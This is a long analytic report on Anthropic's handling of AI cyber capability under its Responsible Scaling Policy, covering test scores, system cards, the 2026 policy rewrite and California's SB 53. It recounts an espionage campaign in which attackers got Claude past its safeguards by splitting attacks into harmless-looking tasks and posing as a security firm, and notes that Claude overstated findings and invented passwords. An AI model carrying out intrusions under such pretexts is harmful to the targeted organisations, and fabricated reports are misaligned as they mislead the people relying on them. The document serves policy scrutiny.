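Opus 4's score of 16 out of 35 does not fit its May score of 22 out of 39. Cybench has 40 challenges, so a set of 35 could leave out at most five of the 39 that Anthropic ran in May. Even if Opus 4 had solved all five, 17 of its solutions would remain. Anthropic must have run the model again or changed how it ran or counted the challenges. Chance could explain a small drop, since a model that rarely solves a challenge may succeed in one set of 30 attempts and fail in the next. But if the same model's score can change by this much, Opus 4.1's two-challenge lead is weak evidence that it was better at hacking.

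Anthropic did not arrange new government tests for Opus 4.1, on the grounds that the results for Opus 4 were still relevant.

### Why did the cards use ASL levels for cyber?

The policy had no formal cyber threshold at any level, but Anthropic's system cards often read as though it did. In February 2025, Anthropic called its harder cyber challenges "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". In May, it labelled its two levels of cyber ability "ASL-3" and "ASL-4". In August, it wrote that it had focused on confirming that Opus 4.1 remained "well below ASL-4 thresholds" in three areas, including cyber, though five pages later it stated that the policy had no formal cyber threshold.

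The cyber sections went back to the 2023 usage, in which an ASL could describe a model as well as its protections. They also used the same terms as the CBRN sections, although no cyber result would have required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards.

The labels were especially misleading for Opus 4. Anthropic had released it under ASL-3 safeguards, but the deployment safeguards covered only CBRN weapons. Its cyber tests seemed to place it below "ASL-4", so a reader could easily have concluded that those safeguards also suited its hacking ability. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 met even the "ASL-3" description for cyber. It had concluded only that the model was not catastrophically risky, which could also be true of a model that helped unskilled criminals a great deal.

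Anthropic dropped the labels in the system card for Opus 4.5, saying it had used them "for convenience". It kept the two threat models under neutral names.

### How did the scores compare with human hackers?

Competitions designed for people offer a rough check on the test results, because their challenges are new and Anthropic did not choose them. Anthropic entered Claude in seven during 2025. In PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished in the top 3% of more than 10,000 teams. It solved nothing in PlaidCTF or DEF CON's qualifying round, which are among the hardest contests, although about 70% of the PlaidCTF teams also solved nothing. In an invitation-only contest run by Airbnb, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th out of about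 180 teams.

In Anthropic's own tests, models also solved easier problems quickly and made little progress on hard ones. The speed matters for the threat model about unskilled groups, because a criminal who wants to attack many weak targets does not need a model that can win the DEF CON hacking competition.

Two of the seven entries were in defensive contests, in which teams protect a network from live attackers. They are among the few published tests of how well Claude could help defenders. Anthropic had said that such help might be a reason not to need stronger safeguards. Claude placed 10th of 28 teams in the qualifying round, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams, and 6th of 9 in the regional final. It also failed in ways that no person would. For example, one server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in, and the pictures of fish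 filled Claude's working memory until it lost track of its task.

Government testing shows how quickly this evidence went out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In September 2025, a month after Opus 4.1's release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of the 37 Cybench challenges Anthropic gave it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but the institute has since reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeds on them 73% of the time.

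## Did any model reach the described capability while the entry was in force?

No public evidence shows that a Claude model clearly met the definition, but at least one probably met a looser reading of it. In September 2025, Anthropic caught attackers using Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found hundreds of zero-days in open-source software but rarely turned a flaw into a working exploit.

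The definition covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic did not apply it in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, its flagship releases between September 2025 and 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

### What the system cards reported

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that the policy "does not stipulate a formal threshold for cyber capabilities at any ASL level" and that these capabilities needed ongoing assessment. It repeated this in almost the same words for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, adding that the policy set no cyber safeguards either. Anthropic released all three models under ASL-3, whose deployment safeguards it had designed for CBRN weapons.

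Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025 and beat earlier Claude models on nearly every cyber test, partly because Anthropic had deliberately worked on its ability to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic expected this ability to help defenders more than attackers, but finding new flaws was also one of the abilities on the watch list.

The tests now included CyberGym, a public benchmark built from past flaws in real software. A model gets a program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that makes the program crash. Sonnet 4.5 caused 197 crashes that needed to be assessed for severity, which Anthropic estimated would take a person between 1.5 and 10 days. Sonnet 4.5 spent about three hours building its own method for sorting them and picked out six strong candidates.

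Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on the hardest tests, solving almost none of the expert-level challenges among the 23 that Anthropic had developed with Irregular. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes cases in which the model identified a correct route to a solution but never tried it. Irregular judged that Sonnet 4.5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

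Anthropic no longer gave models the Incalmo toolkit on the cyber ranges, but Sonnet 4.5 still stole data from a simulated 30-machine network where every earlier model had failed. On five other ranges, however, no Claude model obtained anything of value. Anthropic called these failures a critical gap and concluded that current models could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events.

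In November, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 had an average success rate of 82% on a single attempt at its Cybench challenges, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. It concluded that the model did not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities, as it had for Opus 4. It listed the first unassisted solution of a network challenge by a Claude model as one sign of progress, but it had already reported this in May, when Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges. Anthropic seems to have carried the passage over from the older card, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic reconsidered the question for Opus 4.5.

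By February 2026, Anthropic considered its cyber tests saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to register further progress. Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic ran at least once in 30 attempts, and averaged 93% on a single attempt. Its results by category, with up to 30 attempts at each challenge, were far above those of Opus 4 nine months earlier:

| Category | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
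|---|---|---|
| Web | 12 of 15 | 13 of 13 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 16 of 18 |
| Server exploitation | 5 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Networks | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 31 of 58 | 45 of 49 |

The totals differ, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The Opus 4.6 card is also inconsistent, describing four network challenges but reporting five solved.

"Saturated" was a slight exaggeration. Opus 4.6 scored 66% on a single attempt at CyberGym. Its weakest category was server exploitation, which Anthropic used as its rule-out evaluation, and it solved five of those challenges, the same number as Opus 4. This is some evidence that the model was still limited in server exploitation, but it rests on two unsolved challenges.

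Anthropic also changed its conclusion. It wrote that Opus 4.6 failed at many of the hardest tasks in its red-teaming but showed signs of abilities the company had expected to appear later. Neither of the card's two passages on cyber risk repeats the verdict that the model lacked catastrophically risky capabilities. If the CBRN rules had applied, Anthropic would have needed to show that the model was below a threshold, and tests that the model had nearly completed would have been weak evidence of that.

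### The espionage campaign

The attack that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 is a different kind of evidence because it involved real attackers and real networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of its roughly 30 targets.

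The attackers chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploit code, collected passwords, moved between machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People approved the step from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of what to take. Anthropic's web summary estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

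Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples, excluding the time they spent building the framework. Their share of the time may also understate their role, since ten minutes spent deciding whether to attack may matter more than an hour of scanning.

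Outsiders have had little to check this account against. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would help other security teams look for the same intruders. The day after publishing its web summary, Anthropic corrected the attackers' peak activity from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

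Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic did not name the model the attackers used. But it detected the campaign about two weeks before releasing Sonnet 4.5, so they were presumably using an older model. If that was Opus 4.1, Anthropic had run only part of its cyber tests on it.

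### Did a model discover zero-day exploit chains?

Opus 4.6 could discover zero-days. Before releasing it, Anthropic's red team put the model in an isolated environment with open-source code and standard bug-finding tools, but gave it no special instructions. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), it found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic had each one validated. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AISI, also found new flaws in both open- and closed-source software in a week of testing the model.

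Some people online dismissed the 500 flaws as advertising. A former vulnerability researcher quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026) disagreed. The researcher thought finding flaws might suit language models better than any other programming task, because the work depends on recognising patterns, there are many public examples to learn from, and a model can quickly check whether an attempt has worked.

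A chain also needs working exploits, and Opus 4.6 was much worse at writing those. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total.

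Both exploits worked only because the researchers had switched off some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. To attack an ordinary copy of Firefox, Opus 4.6 would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

A broader test showed a similar limit. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* describes an Anthropic benchmark with about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, each took complete control of a program's execution once. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, did so on ten fully patched targets.

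The espionage campaign does not supply the missing evidence that a model reached the described capability. In one example, Anthropic lists developing an "exploit chain" among Claude's tasks. That attack began with a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. But Anthropic did not report that the flaw was new, and it stressed that the attackers relied little on advanced exploits.

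The public evidence therefore falls short of this example if the model has to complete the chain itself. The broader phrase about enhancing attacks is easier to meet because a state hacking team could write the exploits. Nobody has published a test of how much such a team could do with Opus 4.6.

### Did a model develop complex malware?

This can't be judged, because none of the three cards includes a test of writing malware. Opus 4.6 solved every reverse engineering challenge, which is relevant to analysing malware, but writing malware is a different skill.

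The campaign does little to answer the question either. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and most of their own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. They may not have needed complex malware, so its absence does not show that Claude was unable to write it.

The case suggests that complex malware was a poor warning sign. Anthropic concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes from combining ordinary tools, not from technical invention. A model could help spies break into a government agency without showing that it can write complex malware.

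### Did a model orchestrate extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions?

The campaign came closest here. It was extensive, with attacks on several organisations at the same time, and in at least one of them Claude mapped a whole internal network. It is less clear whether Claude *orchestrated* the campaign. Anthropic describes Claude as directing other copies of itself, but people and ordinary software did part of the orchestrating. The attackers' framework tracked each attack, managed the move from one stage to the next and combined the results.

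Tests of Sonnet 4.5 are consistent with it being able to carry out some intrusions without special software. In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model breaking into a simulated network with standard tools. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote an exploit for it without looking anything up. An organisation that installed its updates would have been safe from this attack, but many do not, and the credit agency Equifax was breached through a known flaw that it had not patched. Schneier thought that AI models were improving at such attacks faster than expected.

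There is almost no evidence about whether the intrusions were hard to detect. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it could see how the attackers were using Claude. It notified the affected organisations but did not report whether any of them had already spotted the intruders. Several requests a second would be conspicuous if they all went to one network, but the attackers were working on many targets. Irregular tested whether Sonnet 4.5 could evade security monitoring but published no separate result for this.

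### What about "sophisticated" and "destructive"?

If the three examples only illustrate the definition, there is a stronger case that the campaign meets it. A model that does 80–90% of the tactical work has automated a significant part of an attack in any ordinary sense of the words, even if Anthropic's estimate is somewhat too high.

The remaining question is whether the attack was "destructive". The attackers stole information and created a hidden account so they could return, but Anthropic reported no damage to the victims' systems. If "destructive" means wiping data or disabling equipment, the campaign falls outside the definition however well Claude performed. If Anthropic used the word for serious attacks in general, spying on government agencies probably qualifies.

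The word "sophisticated" causes a similar problem. Anthropic called the operation highly sophisticated, which fits its coordination and scale but not its tools. If both words are read loosely, a Claude model older than Sonnet 4.5 had probably met the general description by September 2025, but the evidence does not show that any model met the stricter reading before version 3.0 of the policy.

### Did Anthropic underestimate its models?

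In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic cited feedback from its red-teamers that the model could not conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Six weeks later, Anthropic announced that an apparently weaker model had carried out most of a real campaign. Some outside readers concluded that the card had understated Sonnet 4.5's abilities. One argued that system cards are likely to understate dangerous abilities because people keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release.

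Others thought that the card might be literally correct, because the campaign was not very advanced. Learning to run open-source hacking tools is not hard, and many organisations are vulnerable to them. The reader who made this point was not reassured, since a model can do harm without expert skill if simple attacks work. They suspected that Claude's ability to write convincing phishing emails was a bigger security threat than its ability to operate a scanner.

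Another reader pointed out that Anthropic had detected the campaign before it published the card, so it may have known about the attack and decided that "mostly-autonomous" did not describe it. This reader still thought the card understated the model's abilities. But although they found the wording of the watch-list definition very vague, they read it as covering attacks more sophisticated than this one.

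The difference between the tests and the campaign probably explains much of the disagreement. On the ranges, Sonnet 4.5 had standard tools and no specialised support. The attackers had built software around Claude, divided the work into manageable pieces and stayed on hand to catch its mistakes. Anthropic had warned in the same card that better supporting software and more attempts might reveal abilities its tests missed, and the campaign supports that warning.

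One outside researcher thought Opus 4.5 was very likely below the relevant cyber thresholds but considered the evidence in its system card weak. They said most of the tests were close to saturated, and Anthropic had neither specified what result would worry it nor argued for its conclusion. The researcher's confidence rested largely on other grounds, including the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a huge jump from earlier models. They wanted Anthropic either to set a cyber threshold or to admit that it was guessing.

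The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the Opus 4.6 assessment as a whole, rather than its treatment of cyber in particular. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and could not be relied on to get the right answer for its next major model.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic based its position on the risk of catastrophe, which the definition did not mention. In the Opus 4.5 card, published shortly after the campaign became public, Anthropic wrote that it had set no threshold mainly because it was highly uncertain whether a single cyberattack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. No past attack had done so. Anthropic attributed this standard to the policy, although version 2.0 contained no such figures.

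The argument could hold even if a model met the definition. An espionage campaign that succeeds against a handful of targets can be sophisticated and largely automated without causing anything near that level of damage. Anthropic could therefore have acknowledged that a model had reached the described ability and still argued that the ability did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. It would then have had to explain why, as arguably called for by the policy's promise to document important results.

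Anthropic also described the campaign in different ways. Its November report called it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", while the Opus 4.5 system card called it "in part automated by AI". Both descriptions can be true of an operation in which Claude did most of the work and people made the main decisions, but the milder one appears where Anthropic was explaining why it had no threshold.

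Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that more autonomous models could change the threat and require it to reconsider its tests and safeguards under the policy. With Opus 4.6, it introduced faster detection of cyber misuse and warned that it might block malicious traffic in real time, even though this could hinder legitimate security research. Anthropic was now accepting some of the drawbacks that a cyber threshold might have brought, but it could drop these measures without amending the policy.

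## What became of the cyber entry in the 2026 policy?

Anthropic removed the cyber entry in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That version has no cyber threshold and no watch list, so the threshold that Anthropic had set a goal of writing never appeared. Anthropic had already covered cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53.

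### The four thresholds that remain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table that lists, for each of four thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
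| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
| High-stakes sabotage | Sabotage an organisation that relies on it, raising the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
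| Automated research in key domains | Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |

Williams and Freund point out that the policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyber operations. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. That is true for cyber operations too, but only because the old entry had never required any. Anthropic did give up its promises to consult specialists, test for hacking ability, record important results and consider tiered access.

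The new policy still addresses hacking indirectly. It recommends that developers across the industry should show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include a catastrophic cyberattack. But this recommendation applies only once AI can automate research on the scale described in the last row, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

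If Anthropic publicly released a model that could break into well-defended networks but was no better than its predecessors at biology or AI research, it would have to include the model in its next Risk Report, the new periodic assessment of all its models. However, the report would only have to assess the model against the four thresholds. If Anthropic kept the model for internal use, it might not have to include it at all. Internal models come into scope when they pose significant extra risks, and a footnote limits those to risks arising from the thresholds, so a large gain in hacking ability alone would not count.

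The same gap affects a promise to keep up with competitors. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that was clearly better and no more costly to adopt, but only if the safeguard reduced one of Anthropic's "prioritized risks". A better safeguard against cyber misuse would not obviously qualify.

### Did Anthropic explain the removal?

The policy does not explain why Anthropic removed the cyber entry. In the changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement for the thinking behind it, but does not list individual changes. Williams and Freund, who also found no explanation in the policy, suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyber, radiological and nuclear risks were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

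Anthropic's main arguments for the rewrite were about commitments in general. It argued that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead, and that the old rules gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Neither argument explains why Anthropic removed the only item from a list of dangers that had no required safeguards, since a company can investigate hacking without pausing anything.

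Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of the rewrite, makes the more relevant argument that rigid promises can do harm when a company cannot predict what the right promise will be. They may divert safety staff from more important work or provoke a backlash if they are burdensome and achieve little. This could be a reason not to write a cyber threshold with fixed safeguards, especially because restrictions on hacking also affect programmers. It is a weaker reason to drop the investigation, which was already flexible.

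The closest Anthropic came to a reason is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first report under the new policy. Anthropic explains there that it studies many risks, and mentions its monitoring of AI use in cyberattacks as an example. For the policy, though, it prefers to concentrate on a few dangers because it expects this to produce stronger safeguards, which may partly carry over to others. It gives criteria for choosing them but does not apply the criteria to cyberattacks by name:

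- **Damage and likelihood.** Anthropic looks for high potential damage combined with a high chance of it happening.
- **The role of AI.** AI must clearly add to the risk from existing technology.
- **History.** Attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
- **Warning.** Prevention matters more when a threat is hard to spot early and respond to.

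The last two probably count most against cyber. No past cyberattack has caused anything like the harm of a major pandemic, and attacks usually provide some warning. Anthropic caught the espionage campaign of September 2025 while it was in progress, and defenders could learn from it. They might not get that chance with an engineered pathogen. But that campaign was also a specific reason to expect AI to change the historical pattern, since Claude did most of the tactical work. And an attack using a hidden stock of zero-day exploits might come with little warning.

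The first criterion is harder to apply. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates expected damage and sometimes reasons informally. Either way, cyber might rank high if Anthropic counted the combined damage from many ordinary attacks, and much lower if it counted only single catastrophes. Anthropic did not explain which it had counted.

Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. In the same report, Anthropic calls the danger of novel chemical and biological weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model", yet it kept a threshold for that danger.

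### Did cyber return in later versions?

It had not returned by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, has the same four thresholds as version 3.0. So does Anthropic's version 3.4, from July, although the sabotage threshold has a new name, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The changelog covers all four updates and does not mention cyber:

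- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** clarified the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause, and changed how it used internal feedback on Risk Reports.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over external reviews.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** revised the AI research threshold again and changed the rules on the scope, sharing and review of Risk Reports.

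According to Anthropic's update log, version 3.1 clarified two areas that readers had asked about, the definition of the AI research threshold and the question of pausing. Neither was specifically about cyber, but the clarification on pausing has some bearing on it. Anthropic confirmed that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it, so it could hold back a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

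Anthropic could have modeled a cyber threshold on its rewritten weapons threshold, which covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists, "e.g., hundreds". Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and it compares the model with the best AI available in 2023. A similar cyber threshold could cover models that let a team do without the few people able to write the most difficult exploits. That would have specified the attacker, the resources and the baseline, which were missing from the 2024 entry. Like the weapons threshold, it would still have been hard to test.

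Anthropic also left cyber out of its main threat models in the August 2026 Risk Report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post about the report, lists the main threat models as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission "odd, even now". He understands the argument that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with it.

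### What does the Frontier Compliance Framework cover?

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September, before it became law, and published its own framework on 19 December. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

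In its announcement, Anthropic lists "cyber offense" alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. The framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. The RSP had never set tiers for cyber operations. The framework also covers safeguards, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents.

The announcement leaves the definition of each tier, and its tests and safeguards, to the framework. Those details determine how strong the commitment is, because SB 53 does not set a cyber threshold that every company must use. The law in effect requires each company to write its own rules and follow them. Anthropic praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they put safety measures into practice.

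The enforceable part is considerable all the same:

- **Following the framework.** A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by the state's attorney general.
- **Explaining changes.** If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **Reporting.** It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

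SB 53 does not require Anthropic to keep the RSP or to include cyber in it, and it does not prohibit the release of a model just because the model is good at hacking. The law would require Anthropic to restrict such a model only if Anthropic's own framework did. Anthropic described the RSP as its "voluntary safety policy", which would reflect what it considered best practice even where that went beyond the law.

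### Which cyberattacks count as catastrophic?

The RSP and SB 53 use "catastrophic risk" to mean different things. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Version 3.0 of the RSP uses the term's "plain meaning", which Anthropic explains as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has no figures and no condition about oversight.

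The NotPetya attack cost about $10 billion, far above the law's damage limit, but did not fundamentally destabilise global systems. The table applies both definitions to NotPetya and to a much worse attack, with the model either acting alone or following people's directions.

| Hypothetical attack | SB 53 | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone causes $10 billion in damage | Catastrophic | Probably not |
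| People direct a model through the same attack | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model acting alone cuts off power to several countries for weeks | Catastrophic | Probably catastrophic |
| People direct a model through the same blackout | Probably not | Probably catastrophic |

SB 53 sets a fairly low damage threshold but excludes most attacks in which people stay in charge. The RSP could cover those attacks, but only if the harm was enormous. An attack like NotPetya, carried out by state hackers with AI doing much of the work, would probably fall outside both definitions. Yet both threat models Anthropic had described in its system cards, unskilled criminals and state hackers using Claude, involve people directing the model.

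The word "meaningful" is open to interpretation. A court might decide that the few minutes people spent checking hours of Claude's work in the espionage campaign were not meaningful oversight. Many heavily automated attacks would then count under SB 53 if they did enough damage.

The plain-meaning definition is also vaguer than the test in the Opus 4.5 system card, which was hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Someone could check a past attack against those numbers, but it is much harder to tell when damage becomes "fundamental destabilization". A $200 billion attack would cost about 0.2% of what the world produces in a year, so it might meet the old standard and fail the new one.

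### Did moving cyber to a legal document strengthen the commitment?

There is a good case that it did. Unlike the old watch list, the compliance framework treats cyber as one of the main risks and sets tiers for evaluating models, and a breach can lead to a fine. Anthropic removed the cyber entry from the RSP without giving a reason in the changelog, but the law would require it to publish a justification for any material cut to the cyber part of the compliance framework. In December, Anthropic itself wrote that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improved or competition intensified.

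The timing also supports this case, because Anthropic published the compliance framework 67 days before it dropped the cyber entry from the RSP, so at least one of the two documents always covered cyber. Eleven days before the new RSP, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported that every member company had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, and because of its compliance framework, this was still true of it after February.

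But legal coverage does not explain why Anthropic had to remove cyber from the RSP. Chemical and biological weapons and sabotage are in both documents, and Anthropic could have treated cyber the same way, with a legal minimum in one and a more ambitious plan in the other. Anthropic says the RSP is where it describes best practice beyond what the law requires, but the RSP no longer has an entry for cyber.

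This matters partly because of how the RSP works inside the company. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for chemical and biological weapons. That work needed cooperation from many teams with different priorities, and he thinks it would not have got as far without something like the RSP. He is less sure that the work was worth the effort. If he is right about the RSP's effect, removing cyber gave up a method that had worked for biology. A compliance document might have a similar effect, but staff could also treat it as a list of minimum requirements, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size.

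The public also gets less information. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic gave an overall rating for each of its four dangers, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons, but gave none for cyberattacks. Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks, and some must go to outside reviewers. The policy doesn't guarantee either for cyberattacks. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries, as Williams and Freund mention, but these go to the state and concern the risks of using models internally.

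Anthropic's advice to governments makes the omission harder to defend. In June 2026, four months after removing the cyber entry from its own voluntary policy, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to test them for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. It also wanted society to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposal has four categories of catastrophic risk, including large-scale cyber vulnerabilities. Under the proposal, governments could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

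The move probably made Anthropic's cyber commitments easier to enforce but narrower. Breaching the old entry would have had no legal consequences, so even a modest set of tiers is an improvement if Anthropic has to follow it. But the RSP no longer commits Anthropic to finding out how much hacking ability is too much.

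## How has Anthropic handled stronger cyber capability since February 2026?

Since February 2026 Anthropic has limited its models with the strongest hacking abilities to vetted organisations and blocked many security requests from everyone else, although its Responsible Scaling Policy required neither. The first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, went into wide internal use on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect without a cyber entry. Nothing suggests the two events were connected, but the policy's cyber commitments lapsed just as Anthropic's models became much better at hacking.

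### What could Claude Mythos Preview do?

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, on each of ten attempts. This is weak evidence of progress, because Opus 4.6 also scored 100% after Anthropic corrected some grading errors in the 93% it first reported. Cybench therefore could not distinguish Mythos Preview, which Anthropic refused to release, from a publicly available model.

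A test of exploit writing did separate Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had written only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, and Anthropic turned that exercise into a formal evaluation. The model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and has to write an exploit that runs its own code, with the browser's sandbox left out of the test. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts. Opus 4.6 gained partial control or better in 15.2%.

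Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, full success fell to 4.4%, although the model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts. The model was therefore very good at recognising the flaws that were easiest to exploit, which real attackers need to do, but much less reliable without them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days in real software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. In Linux, the model found several flaws and chained them together, which would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. This is Anthropic's own account, but the maintainers have since patched the OpenBSD and Linux flaws.

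The Linux attack closely matches the first example in the 2024 cyber entry, "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains". On the public evidence, Mythos Preview is the first Claude model that clearly had one of the listed abilities, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks after deleting the list.

Outside testers found a large improvement too. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises. It was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from scouting to full takeover, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that it could attack small, poorly protected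 networks after someone had gained access to them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

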